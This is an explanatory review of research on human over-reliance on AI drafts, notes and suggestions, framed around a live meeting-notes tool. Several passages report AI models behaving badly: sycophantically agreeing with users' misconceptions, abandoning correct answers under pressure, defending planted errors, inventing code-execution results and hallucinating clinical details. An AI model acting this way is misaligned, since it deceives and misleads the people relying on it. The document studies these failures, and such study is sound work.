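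*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested this again with 280 people. Participants used the weather and the time of day to predict how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, and earned a larger bonus for more accurate predictions. They knew a model's predictions for the same task were off by about 80 bikes on average.

One group chose between submitting the model's 20 predictions unchanged and making their own without seeing the model's. Another group had the same choice but could raise or lower each of the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes. Everyone in a third group saw the model's predictions and could change them as much as they liked.

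| | Fixed predictions | Adjustable by up to 50 | Freely adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the model | 51.1% | 73.9% | no choice offered |
| Average error, in bikes | 128.3 | 109.5 | 100.0 |

About half the participants also saw charts of how the weather and the time affected the model's predictions. Among people who had a choice, 63.9% of those who saw the charts chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence that a little control increased use was therefore much clearer than the evidence that explaining how the model worked did.

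People's changes mostly didn't help. Those who could adjust the predictions freely were off by 100 bikes on average, compared with the model's usual error of 80. They probably did better than the group with fixed predictions because they all started from the model's numbers, while nearly half of the other group didn't use them. Sixty-eight participants beat the model, and 67 of those had seen its predictions. But most people who could edit would have earned more by leaving the predictions alone, so in this experiment they relied on the AI too little.

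### When more use becomes over-reliance

Using an AI more often helps people who would do worse without it and harms people who would do better. Suppose a tool labels 100 points in a long discussion as advantages or drawbacks, and the product manager would label 60 of them correctly by herself. If she can't edit the labels, she accepts 50 and decides the rest herself. If she can edit them, she feels more comfortable with the tool and accepts 80. (Assume that she can't tell which labels are wrong and makes no edits to the ones she accepts.)

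| | Accepts 50 labels | Accepts 80 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right 90% of the time | 75 points correct | 84 points correct |
| Tool is right 50% of the time | 55 points correct | 52 points correct |

With the better tool, she gets more points right overall, but her over-reliance increases because she accepts 8 wrong labels instead of 5. If she then corrected half of those 8 and left the right labels alone, she would have 88 correct.

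Being able to edit an AI's drafts doesn't guarantee that people will use them. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York whose system drafted replies to patients' messages. They could edit the drafts but used them only 19.4% of the time. This may partly be because the system drafted replies even to messages that nobody answered, so many drafts may have been unnecessary.

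Correcting AI drafts also takes effort. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and their doctors. The time these mistakes can take gives a busy doctor a good reason to ignore a draft.

### Editing a draft that contains a fabrication

*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) describes an experiment in which 34 employees of a large company edited AI answers to questions about topics such as health insurance, leave and travel. Each employee received eight questions, each with a draft answer and the company document that covered it. Four of the drafts were accurate. The other four, written by models that are now very old, were plausible but not supported by the document. The instructions warned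 that the AI could be wrong and told participants to check its answers against the document.

Most people checked the AI's drafts, using the text in 92% of tasks where it was accurate and 13% of tasks where it was fabricated. But people who rejected a false draft still had to find the right answer themselves. The researchers judged the quality of the final answers with six yes/no questions, and scores averaged 5.77 with accurate drafts and only 4.34 with fabricated ones.

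The fabrications may not have caused the whole difference, because they always appeared with the same four questions, which may have been harder. In one of them, an employee asked how many days of maternity leave she would get, and the correct reply was that the agent didn't know and she should ask her manager.

When people did use false text, they often edited it without removing the error. One draft about hotel bookings for personal trips wrongly stated that employees could use their corporate credit card. Participants did one of five things with it:

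- They copied it exactly.
- They copied it and changed a few words.
- They shortened it but kept the false claim.
- They added other material from the document that didn't correct it.
- They kept the false claim and added the correct rule, which was to use a personal card.

The last of these is the most surprising, because the editor had found the right information and still sent a reply that contradicted itself. Someone correcting live notes could easily do the same, since adding a new line takes less attention than finding an old one and deciding to delete it.

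Some people adopted a false claim without copying it. One participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's draft and replaced their answer with a reworded version of its false claim. The researchers judged that people had used the AI's text in 142 of the 272 tasks, including 45 where nobody had pressed the copy button. A company that measured reliance by counting copies would have missed nearly a third of these cases.

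Ashktorab and colleagues also compared types of user, but their categories don't fit their other results. They classify 19 of the 34 participants as never using an accurate draft, which is impossible if people used accurate drafts 92% of the time.

### Prompts that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick decision to make the user think about it. Ashktorab and colleagues tested three, each with about a third of the participants. One group had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's, another had to read the document before seeing the rest of the task, and the third saw the document with the passages most similar to the AI's draft highlighted. Each participant had their group's forcing function in half of their tasks.

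None of the three significantly reduced the use of false text or the loss of quality that came with it. People used only 13% of the fabricated drafts, which left little room for improvement, and the groups, at about 11 people each, were too small to detect a modest benefit.

Having to write first may even have made people rely more on the AI in tasks without that step. In those tasks, people in the writing group used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that the writing was tiring, so people relied on the AI when they could. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but one participant complained that "it's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch".

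Earlier research on simpler decisions was more encouraging. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that forcing functions reduced over-reliance on an AI's suggestions, although people most disliked the ones that worked best. Unlike someone who has to pick one option, someone editing text can keep both their own answer and the AI's, as the contradictory reply about credit cards shows.

A prompt can also make people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bo and colleagues gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at following right advice and rejecting wrong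 advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after deciding badly.

A live tool could ask the product manager to mark a point as an advantage or a drawback before showing her the AI's label. This would take one tap and give her an opinion to compare with the AI's. Asking her to define "pre-training" before showing her the card wouldn't be sensible.

### What heavy over-reliers do

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people working with a faulty AI assistant. (This is not the Liu who led the StopGap study.) Participants had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: ranking 15 items by their value for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarising a 700-word science article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen.

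The researchers instructed the assistant, which used GPT-4, to give a wrong ranking, make 11 errors about the article and include 20 false travel details, such as incorrect admission prices. They also told it to defend its errors if questioned. For the summary and the trip, the over-reliance score was the share of these errors that remained in the participant's finished work. For the ranking, the score depended on how much worse people did with the assistant than without it.

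Software then grouped similar stretches of activity, and the researchers looked for those that went with unusually high or low scores.

| Behaviour | High over-reliance | Low over-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | 5–6 copies or pastes a minute, often of whole paragraphs | 1–3 a minute, sometimes followed by typing or deleting |
| Starting (article and trip) | No distinctive pattern | Read the task page carefully first |
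| Consulting the AI (ranking) | Went back to its answer for each item | Read its answer, then ranked several items alone |
| Editing (article) | Scrolled quickly and moved long blocks of text | Went to a precise place and changed the wording there |
| Doubting (ranking) | Paused, questioned the AI, then accepted its answer | No distinctive pattern |

People with low scores often had their own idea before they used the AI's text. One described having "a rough outline in my mind", and another wrote most of the summary alone and borrowed a few of GPT's sentences.

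The nine people in the last row did have doubts. Their follow-up questions included "But there is no air on the moon?", a good objection to a list that ranks matches highly. But they were asking the system that had made the mistake, and it replied with another plausible argument. One participant who explained their disagreement to the AI said "it convinced me".

These patterns don't show that careful editing prevents over-reliance. The score for the article and the trip counted errors left in the text, so anyone who cut or rewrote more of it would probably have removed some errors by accident. People who edited carefully may also have known more or cared more about the task. Participants also had little time and instructions to use the AI, both of which encouraged copying.

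Still, the findings suggest that a tool could track how people edit as well as how much. Students in the live lecture experiment rarely changed the automatic notes they added, which resembles the pasting done by people who relied far too much on the AI. But those notes were accurate, so accepting them wasn't over-reliance.

### Doctors who correct AI visit notes

AI scribes listen to a medical appointment and draft a note, which the doctor edits and signs for the patient's record. This is one of the closest parallels to editing live meeting notes, because the editor took part in the conversation. But a listener in a meeting may have to correct the notes while someone is still talking, whereas a doctor can wait until the patient has left.

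*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 trial at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The doctors assessed 356 of the drafts from their own appointments and found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and information from the conversation that the scribe had wrongly included or attributed to the wrong person in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another told a patient to take aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan.

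A more recent audit found problems in a similar share of drafts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some of them scripted. Two AI models reviewed possible errors and tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of the 565 notes. Some notes of telephone consultations recorded physical examinations, which couldn't have taken place.

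The exact percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the standard used to judge errors. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instructions to the reviewing models, the share of possible errors that the models confirmed ranged from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

How much doctors edit varies just as widely. In the Davis trial, doctors changed a median of 9% of the words in a note, but individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Some of this variation reflects speciality, since ear, nose and throat specialists changed much more than family doctors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British general practitioners who use scribes, 41% said they corrected nearly all their notes and 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer.

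Doctors in the Davis trial left 14.9% of notes unedited. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) uses this figure to argue that doctors are tempted to stop checking a scribe that is nearly always right. The worry is reasonable, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because many of the unedited notes may have needed no changes. Doctors found no problems in 68% of the sample of drafts they assessed. Taylor and colleagues, who ran the trial, did not compare edits with errors or check the signed notes, so their results can't show how many mistakes the doctors missed.

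Other research on the errors that remain after review has produced very different results. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition errors often leave a word that doesn't fit the sentence, so they are probably easier to find than a fluent false statement in an AI summary.

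Doctors did much worse in a simulation that Biro and colleagues published in 2025. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors handled 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Even so, 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

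The share of errors that doctors miss matters at the scale of a hospital. If 5.3% of the drafts in the Davis trial had contained a potentially serious error, that would have been about 400 drafts. Doctors who missed 70% of these, as in the simulation, would have signed about 280, compared with about 40 for doctors who missed 10%. The true number is unknown, and doctors may well catch more errors in a note about a patient they have just seen than in a reply to a written message.

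### Does editing keep people alert or falsely reassure them?

None of the studies of drafts and notes compared people who could edit a faulty draft with people who got the same draft but couldn't edit it, so they can't show directly how editing affects over-reliance. They show what people do when they can edit, which indirectly supports two opposing arguments.

Editing may keep people alert, because someone who has to finish a text and sign it has a reason to read it closely, and each correction reminds them that the AI makes mistakes. People who built their own maps in the MeetMap study reported being more critical of the AI's pieces because they felt responsible for the result. Doctors' edits also suggest that they check the content. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, researchers examined edits to notes from 200 appointments. The most common changes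 were to orders such as lab tests (40.0%), to symptoms (30.3%) and to prescriptions (27.3%). Changes to style were much rarer (7.2%).

Doctors can also catch statements that an AI has made up entirely. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a test in which six doctors edited AI drafts of the notes patients receive when they leave an emergency department. One of the 50 drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the false statement, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. This is only one error, but the result fits the finding from tutoring that people who know less are worse at noticing an AI's mistakes.

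The opposing view is that editing gives people a false sense of having checked. After correcting several details, a person may feel that the whole text is reliable. A list of corrections can't rule this out, because it shows only the errors people found.

The doctors' simulation offers some evidence for this view. If the published ranges apply to each faulty draft, 7 to 9 of the 20 doctors sent a given draft unedited, while 13 to 15 failed to fix its error, so between 4 and 8 must have edited the draft without fixing the error. Changing a draft is easy to mistake for checking it. But the simulation did not measure whether editing made the doctors feel more certain, and they might have missed the same errors in a draft they couldn't change.

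Omissions were the most common error in the Davis trial, and *For the record* notes that editors may find them especially hard to spot. But when the six emergency doctors wrote notes without AI, they left out the same items as the AI drafts 58% of the time, which suggests that many of the items weren't important.

Both views could be right about the same person. Suppose the AI notes from the product manager's meeting give the wrong launch date and wrongly define "pre-training" as cleaning data. She corrects the date because she heard the right one in the meeting, but she leaves the definition. When she rereads the notes a week later, she may trust the definition more because she edited the document herself, although nobody seems to have tested this.

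A draft can also influence people who write their own version, an effect known as anchoring. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people read a short story and completed two writing tasks, one with an AI suggestion and one without. The suggestion was a complete answer for the analytical task and a list of key points with a proposed structure for the creative task. The researchers measured how closely each text resembled the suggestion, including texts by people who had never seen it.

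Seeing the complete answer made people's wording, sentence structure and positive or negative tone more similar to the AI's. The overlap in vocabulary rose from 0.104 to 0.128 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing the list of points significantly affected only the tone. Among the 37 people who reported using a suggestion, 22 mentioned taking direction from it and only 10 mentioned its wording, so people may not have noticed some of its influence on their wording.

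The suggestions were accurate, so this influence wasn't over-reliance. The study was also small and exploratory, and its tasks differed in more than the form of the suggestion, so it is uncertain whether the list had less influence because it was less complete. If that is the reason, users would keep more of their own understanding with a live tool that offers a few keywords than with one that offers finished sentences, and the keyword tool's errors would be less likely to end up in their notes.

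## Do users learn where a system fails by correcting it, and what if their correction is wrong?

When the product manager corrects the false card on "pre-training", she may learn that the term means the first, broad stage of training a model, which helps her understand the talk. She may also learn that the tool is unreliable on machine-learning terms, so she knows which cards to doubt next week. An engineer who corrects the same card already knows the term and learns only about the tool. A novice who copies the right definition from a colleague may learn the term without realizing that the tool is unreliable on others like it.

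### Early research on classifiers

The idea that people learn how a system works by correcting it comes partly from research on classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. In explanatory debugging, a classifier shows the reasons for its decision, and the user can correct both the reasons and the decision. For example, if a mail filter marks a colleague's message as spam because it contains the word "offer", the user can give that word less weight. Kulesza and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who could see and correct a classifier's reasons understood it better. However, Honeycutt and colleagues found in 2020 that giving corrections lowered people's trust in the system.

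These results are compatible because understanding a system is different from trusting it. Someone who looks for mistakes to correct will notice more of them. Her lower trust is more accurate if she had overrated the system, but if she already doubted it too much, she will reject even more good output. Seeing the reasons for a mistake probably matters too. A user who corrects only the wrong answer learns that the filter can fail, but one who sees that the word "offer" caused the mistake can predict which other messages the filter will get wrong.

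### Practising on an AI's mistakes

He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024), in *To Err Is AI!*, tested whether debugging an AI helps people decide when to rely on it. (A different He led the fact-checking study.) They had 234 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. Participants judged each review without the AI's help, then saw its verdict and the ten words that had influenced it most, and could change their answer. Everyone judged ten reviews, practised on eight, and judged ten more. The AI was right about eight reviews in each set of ten.

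During practice, 177 participants debugged the AI. They decided whether its verdict was right and adjusted the weights of the highlighted words, then saw what they had missed. The others judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

Debugging did not help people judge how good the AI was. Participants thought the AI had been right on 6.0 of the ten reviews before debugging and 5.9 afterwards, although the true figure was 8 both times. When their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 38% of the time before debugging and 30% afterwards. Their final accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. These changes did not differ significantly from those in the group that did no debugging, so tiredness may have contributed, as the session took 51 minutes on average.

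The practice may also have made the AI seem less accurate than it was. The AI was wrong about four of the eight practice reviews but only two in ten of the others, so anyone who took the practice as typical would have trusted it too little. Some of the feedback was also hard to turn into a useful rule, such as the explanation that the AI had given the wrong weight to words like "Hotel" and "the".

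Users of a live tool also see a skewed sample of its errors. The product manager remembers the cards she corrected but doesn't know about the false ones she missed. For example, her corrections could make her too suspicious of acronyms while she keeps trusting the definitions that are most often wrong.

### Teaching people where a model fails

Telling people what a model gets wrong may work better. In Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues' *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), 20 people decided whether they would use GPT-3.5 for each of 20 multiple-choice questions. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen became better at predicting the model's failures, and the average improvement was large (0.88 standard deviations).

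The lessons also made some predictions worse. Accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for questions on global facts, but it fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Participants seem to have applied some descriptions to the wrong questions. The study had no group that judged the questions twice without any teaching, and its participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The overall gain is encouraging, but other users might not benefit as much.

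Being able to predict a model's failures may not help people answer correctly. In 2023, Mozannar and colleagues taught people similar descriptions, but those people answered questions no more accurately with the model's help. Both results can be true, because someone may know that the model will probably fail and still not know the answer. A listener who doubts a card may not know the correct information either, but she can ask the speaker.

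Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a pattern of failure is worth teaching:

Coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

Error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / right answers that fit the pattern

Suppose the product manager sees 1,200 cards over 20 meetings, and 60 are false. Of the 120 cards that explain company acronyms, 30 are false and the other 90 are right. If she followed the rule "check the acronyms", she would check a tenth of the cards and examine half of the false ones, a coverage of 30/60, or 50%. The rule's error ratio is 30/90, or 0.33. She could hardly discover this rule from one meeting with three false cards, but a company could find it by pooling many users' corrections and then share it with everyone.

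With better models, users may have fewer rules to learn about where the system fails. Stringham and colleagues looked for groups of school mathematics problems with an error ratio of at least 0.5, meaning at least one wrong answer for every two right ones. GPT-3.5 had five such groups, which contained 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which contained 11.2% of its errors.

### How often users' corrections are right

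Pooled corrections are useful only if most of them are right, and people who lack the knowledge to notice an error often can't fix it either. In *INTELLIEXPLAIN*, Yan, LaToza and Yao (2024) had ten beginners use GPT-3.5 to write database queries and short Python programs. They chose 20 tasks that the model had got wrong at first. Participants tried to correct the code in 52% of conversations about queries and 66% of those about Python. Only 38% of their feedback on queries and 42% of their feedback on Python was accurate about what to fix.

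One participant usefully corrected the model by pointing out that a country's official languages are not necessarily its predominant ones. About 43% of participants' instructions were accurate, both for queries and for Python. When the instructions were accurate, the model fixed the code 60% of the time for queries and 94% for Python. If inaccurate instructions never worked, about a quarter of all instructions for queries and two-fifths of those for Python led to a fix.

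Some participants tried to find the error by asking GPT-3.5 to show what happened when the code ran. The model could not run the code and sometimes invented a result that matched the expected one, so a broken program appeared to work.

These figures come from an old model and from tasks it had already failed, so they don't show how often a listener's corrections would be right. The beginners had nothing to compare the code with, whereas the people who edited lecture captions could check them against the speaker's words and got 77% of their edits right.

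Yan and colleagues gave another ten beginners a version that explained the code in plain language and asked for feedback on the explanation. This group solved more tasks in less time. People may therefore give better corrections when they can respond to how the system interpreted a request, rather than to technical output they can't read.

Yan and colleagues' participants also started with faulty code, so a bad instruction usually left them no worse off. In a live tool, however, a wrong correction may replace a good definition.

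### When an AI agrees with a mistake

An AI could point out a wrong correction, but language models often agree with the user instead, a tendency known as sycophancy. In Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues' *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 undergraduates new to machine learning each tried to improve two faulty models, one with help from an agreeable chatbot and the other with a chatbot more likely to correct them. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1 and received the same information about each student's misconceptions, but the researchers instructed only the agreeable one to go along with them.

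Students achieved an average of 49% of the possible improvement with the more critical chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% was not significantly different from no improvement. Students expressed misconceptions and relied on advice about equally often with both chatbots, but unhelpful over-reliance took up 47% of the work with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the more critical one.

The students also rated how sure they were of 12 statements about each task before and after using the chatbot. The critical chatbot moved their wrong beliefs significantly towards the truth, but the agreeable one did not. The number of correct beliefs did not differ significantly, so the clearest effect was on students' confidence in right and wrong ideas. One student followed the agreeable chatbot into several rounds of irrelevant code and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

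Seventeen of the 24 students (71%) did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five mentioned only differences such as tone or formatting. Students also rated the two about equally helpful and reliable. Some blamed themselves for what the agreeable chatbot did. One thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because they hadn't asked open-ended questions.

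Being corrected didn't help everyone. One student believed that a model with only six features couldn't overfit (learn its training data too closely). The critical chatbot said the model was overfitting, but the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot unreliable.

This was a small study with an AI designed to be agreeable, and the researchers encouraged students to state their hypotheses, which gave the AI something to agree with. In Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene's *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), the AI was not instructed to be agreeable. Sixty people ranked items by their value for survival, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o, then gave a final ranking. On average, people's first lists contained about two items that experts would have left out. The more such items a list had, the more appeared in the AI's advice. When the AI repeated a larger share of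 someone's errors, its advice was worse and so was that person's final ranking.

GPT-4o may have repeated users' errors because language models tend to reuse whatever is already in a conversation, rather than to please them. Koyuturk and colleagues trained some participants to leave their assumptions out of prompts and ask for criticism. The AI was then less likely to give a wrong item the same rank as the user had, but it repeated wrong items about as often overall. A false definition in the product manager's notes could end up in a later AI summary in the same way, even if she never asks whether it is right.

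### How often models abandon a right answer

Current models still give way under pressure, though instructions can reduce this a lot. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations with a simulated user who kept pressing for a particular answer. On average, the models abandoned a well-supported position without good reason in 33% of 390 scenarios, with individual models ranging from 14% to 46%. Prompting them to put accuracy first reduced the average to 5%. With that prompt, an AI judge found no case in which a model refused to change its position when the user offered good evidence.

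The accuracy prompt made most of the models colder towards users who had shared their feelings, but that hardly matters on a definition card. The scenarios were also harder than ordinary use, because the researchers wrote two versions of each and, where possible, kept one that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the eight models, had failed. Many concerned personal or workplace disputes, so the 33% doesn't show how often a model would abandon a correct definition.

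A model that never changed its answer would be no better, because users are sometimes right. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026; not the Lee who ran the study on Nobel laureates) therefore measured both whether models abandoned right answers and whether they corrected wrong ones. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, were told "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and answered again. Some could write only a short reply before the final answer, while others had room to reason.

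If a is the share of answers that were right at first, k the share of right answers that the model abandons, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs, then:

Change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

An objection therefore helps when a is below the break-even point, c / (c + k). The table shows four of Lee's results. MMLU and ARC are sets of test questions.

| Model and test | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even point | Change in accuracy |
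|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, short replies | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | 59.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU, long replies | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | 76.1% | +5.7 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, MMLU, long replies | 59.0% | 19.7% | 33.7% | 63.1% | +2.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC, long replies | 76.6% | 12.8% | 36.8% | 74.2% | −1.2 points |

Only the gain of 5.7 points is statistically significant. Room to reason mostly helped Qwen3-4B repair wrong answers, which is a disadvantage for live tools because they have to reply quickly. Two other small models, tested in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), did much worse. They abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers and repaired only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. Objections would help those models only if fewer than about a quarter of their answers were right to begin with.

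For a live tool, the result depends heavily on which cards the user challenges. Suppose the product manager's tool reacted as Qwen3-4B did with long replies. If she challenged all 60 cards, it would on average fix 1.3 of the 3 false ones and abandon 7.8 of the 57 right ones. If she challenged only four, two of them false, it would fix 0.9 and abandon 0.3. An "Are you sure?" button is therefore useful when the user has good reasons for doubt, but harmful if she presses it on every card.

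The wording of an objection also affects how often a model changes its answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven leading models, mostly on moral questions without an agreed answer. When a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often than it did without the comment. When the user expressed only mild doubt, the increase was 5 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, mild doubt had a larger effect (22 points) than the opposite opinion (13 points). On arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any working.

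Users who correct a live tool usually supply a replacement, such as a new definition, and doing so makes models more likely to accept the correction. In Gupta, Jindal and colleagues' *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), naming a specific answer in the objection raised the share of replies that matched that answer by 14 to 50 percentage points.

Models don't seem to be good at telling whether a user's correction is right. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested mostly small models and found that they followed both right and wrong answers supplied by a user. For 81 questions that one model still got wrong when asked again, giving it the right answer corrected 75% to 95% of the errors, depending on the wording. Asking again or starting a new chat corrected almost none. But giving a plausible wrong answer also turned many right answers wrong. When not given the answer, Lee's models corrected more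 errors than Tran's, perhaps because they could reason about four options, whereas Tran's had to recall a short fact.

### Apply the correction, question it or show both

A tool can apply a user's correction silently, question it, or keep both versions and show evidence for each. No study seems to have compared these designs directly, but the research on wrong corrections suggests when each makes sense.

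Applying a correction silently is the fastest option and often the right one. If the product manager changes "Texas Southern University" to "Technology Strategy Unit", she knows better than the tool what her company calls its departments, and an argument would waste her time. The same goes for edits to her own notes, which she should be free to word as she likes. But she may take silence as agreement. If she replaces a correct definition with a wrong one, she gets no hint of the mistake, like the students whose chatbot went along with their misconceptions.

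A system can prevent this by questioning the user's correction, but only if the user notices and understands the objection. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 English, German and Chinese speakers rated false statements before and after reading AI replies to them. Among English and German speakers, belief fell reliably only when the AI plainly called the statement false. Even then, they rated the statement inaccurate less than half the time (47% for English speakers and 44% for German speakers). When the AI only hinted at the problem, both groups did so 29% of the time. Chinese speakers' beliefs changed significantly only when the AI first affirmed the statement and then hinted at the problem.

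The replies were also long, averaging about 47 lines, and the disagreement typically took up only two or three. A live tool would do better with one plain sentence, such as "Pre-training usually means the first stage of training, not cleaning data." But the tool may be wrong. In the study of heavy over-reliers, people who questioned a faulty assistant got another plausible argument, and some accepted it. If a tool defended every card, users would learn to stop correcting it.

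If the glossary keeps both versions, nobody has to decide immediately who is right. After the meeting, it could show the tool's definition beside the product manager's, with the sentence in which the speaker used the term. If the researcher said that pre-training took three weeks on 500 chips, that sentence fits the product manager's correction better than the tool's "cleaning data". Two definitions without any evidence would probably help less. In the study on Nobel laureates, contradictory passages made people stop and think but didn't seem to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

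To correct an error, evidence has to settle the question, and a tool can't always determine whether it does. In Tran's tests, retrieved sentences that contained the right answer repaired 67% to 76% of persistent errors. Sentences that didn't contain it repaired at most 16% and made models abandon up to 70% of their right answers. A filter that judged the evidence without access to the right answer repaired few errors. The tests were on models, not people, but a listener who sees an irrelevant source beside a definition could easily make the same mistake.

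During the talk, a sensible design would save the product manager's correction immediately, mark it as hers and keep the original. Questions and evidence can wait until she has time to read them. More caution is needed before the tool shows the new definition to other people or uses it to change later cards. Corrections have helped speech recognisers adapt to individual speakers, but in that case a hearing partner could compare each word with the sound. A wrong correction in the product manager's own notes misleads only her, but in a glossary shared by a ten-person team it would also reach nine colleagues, who might well assume that someone had already checked it.
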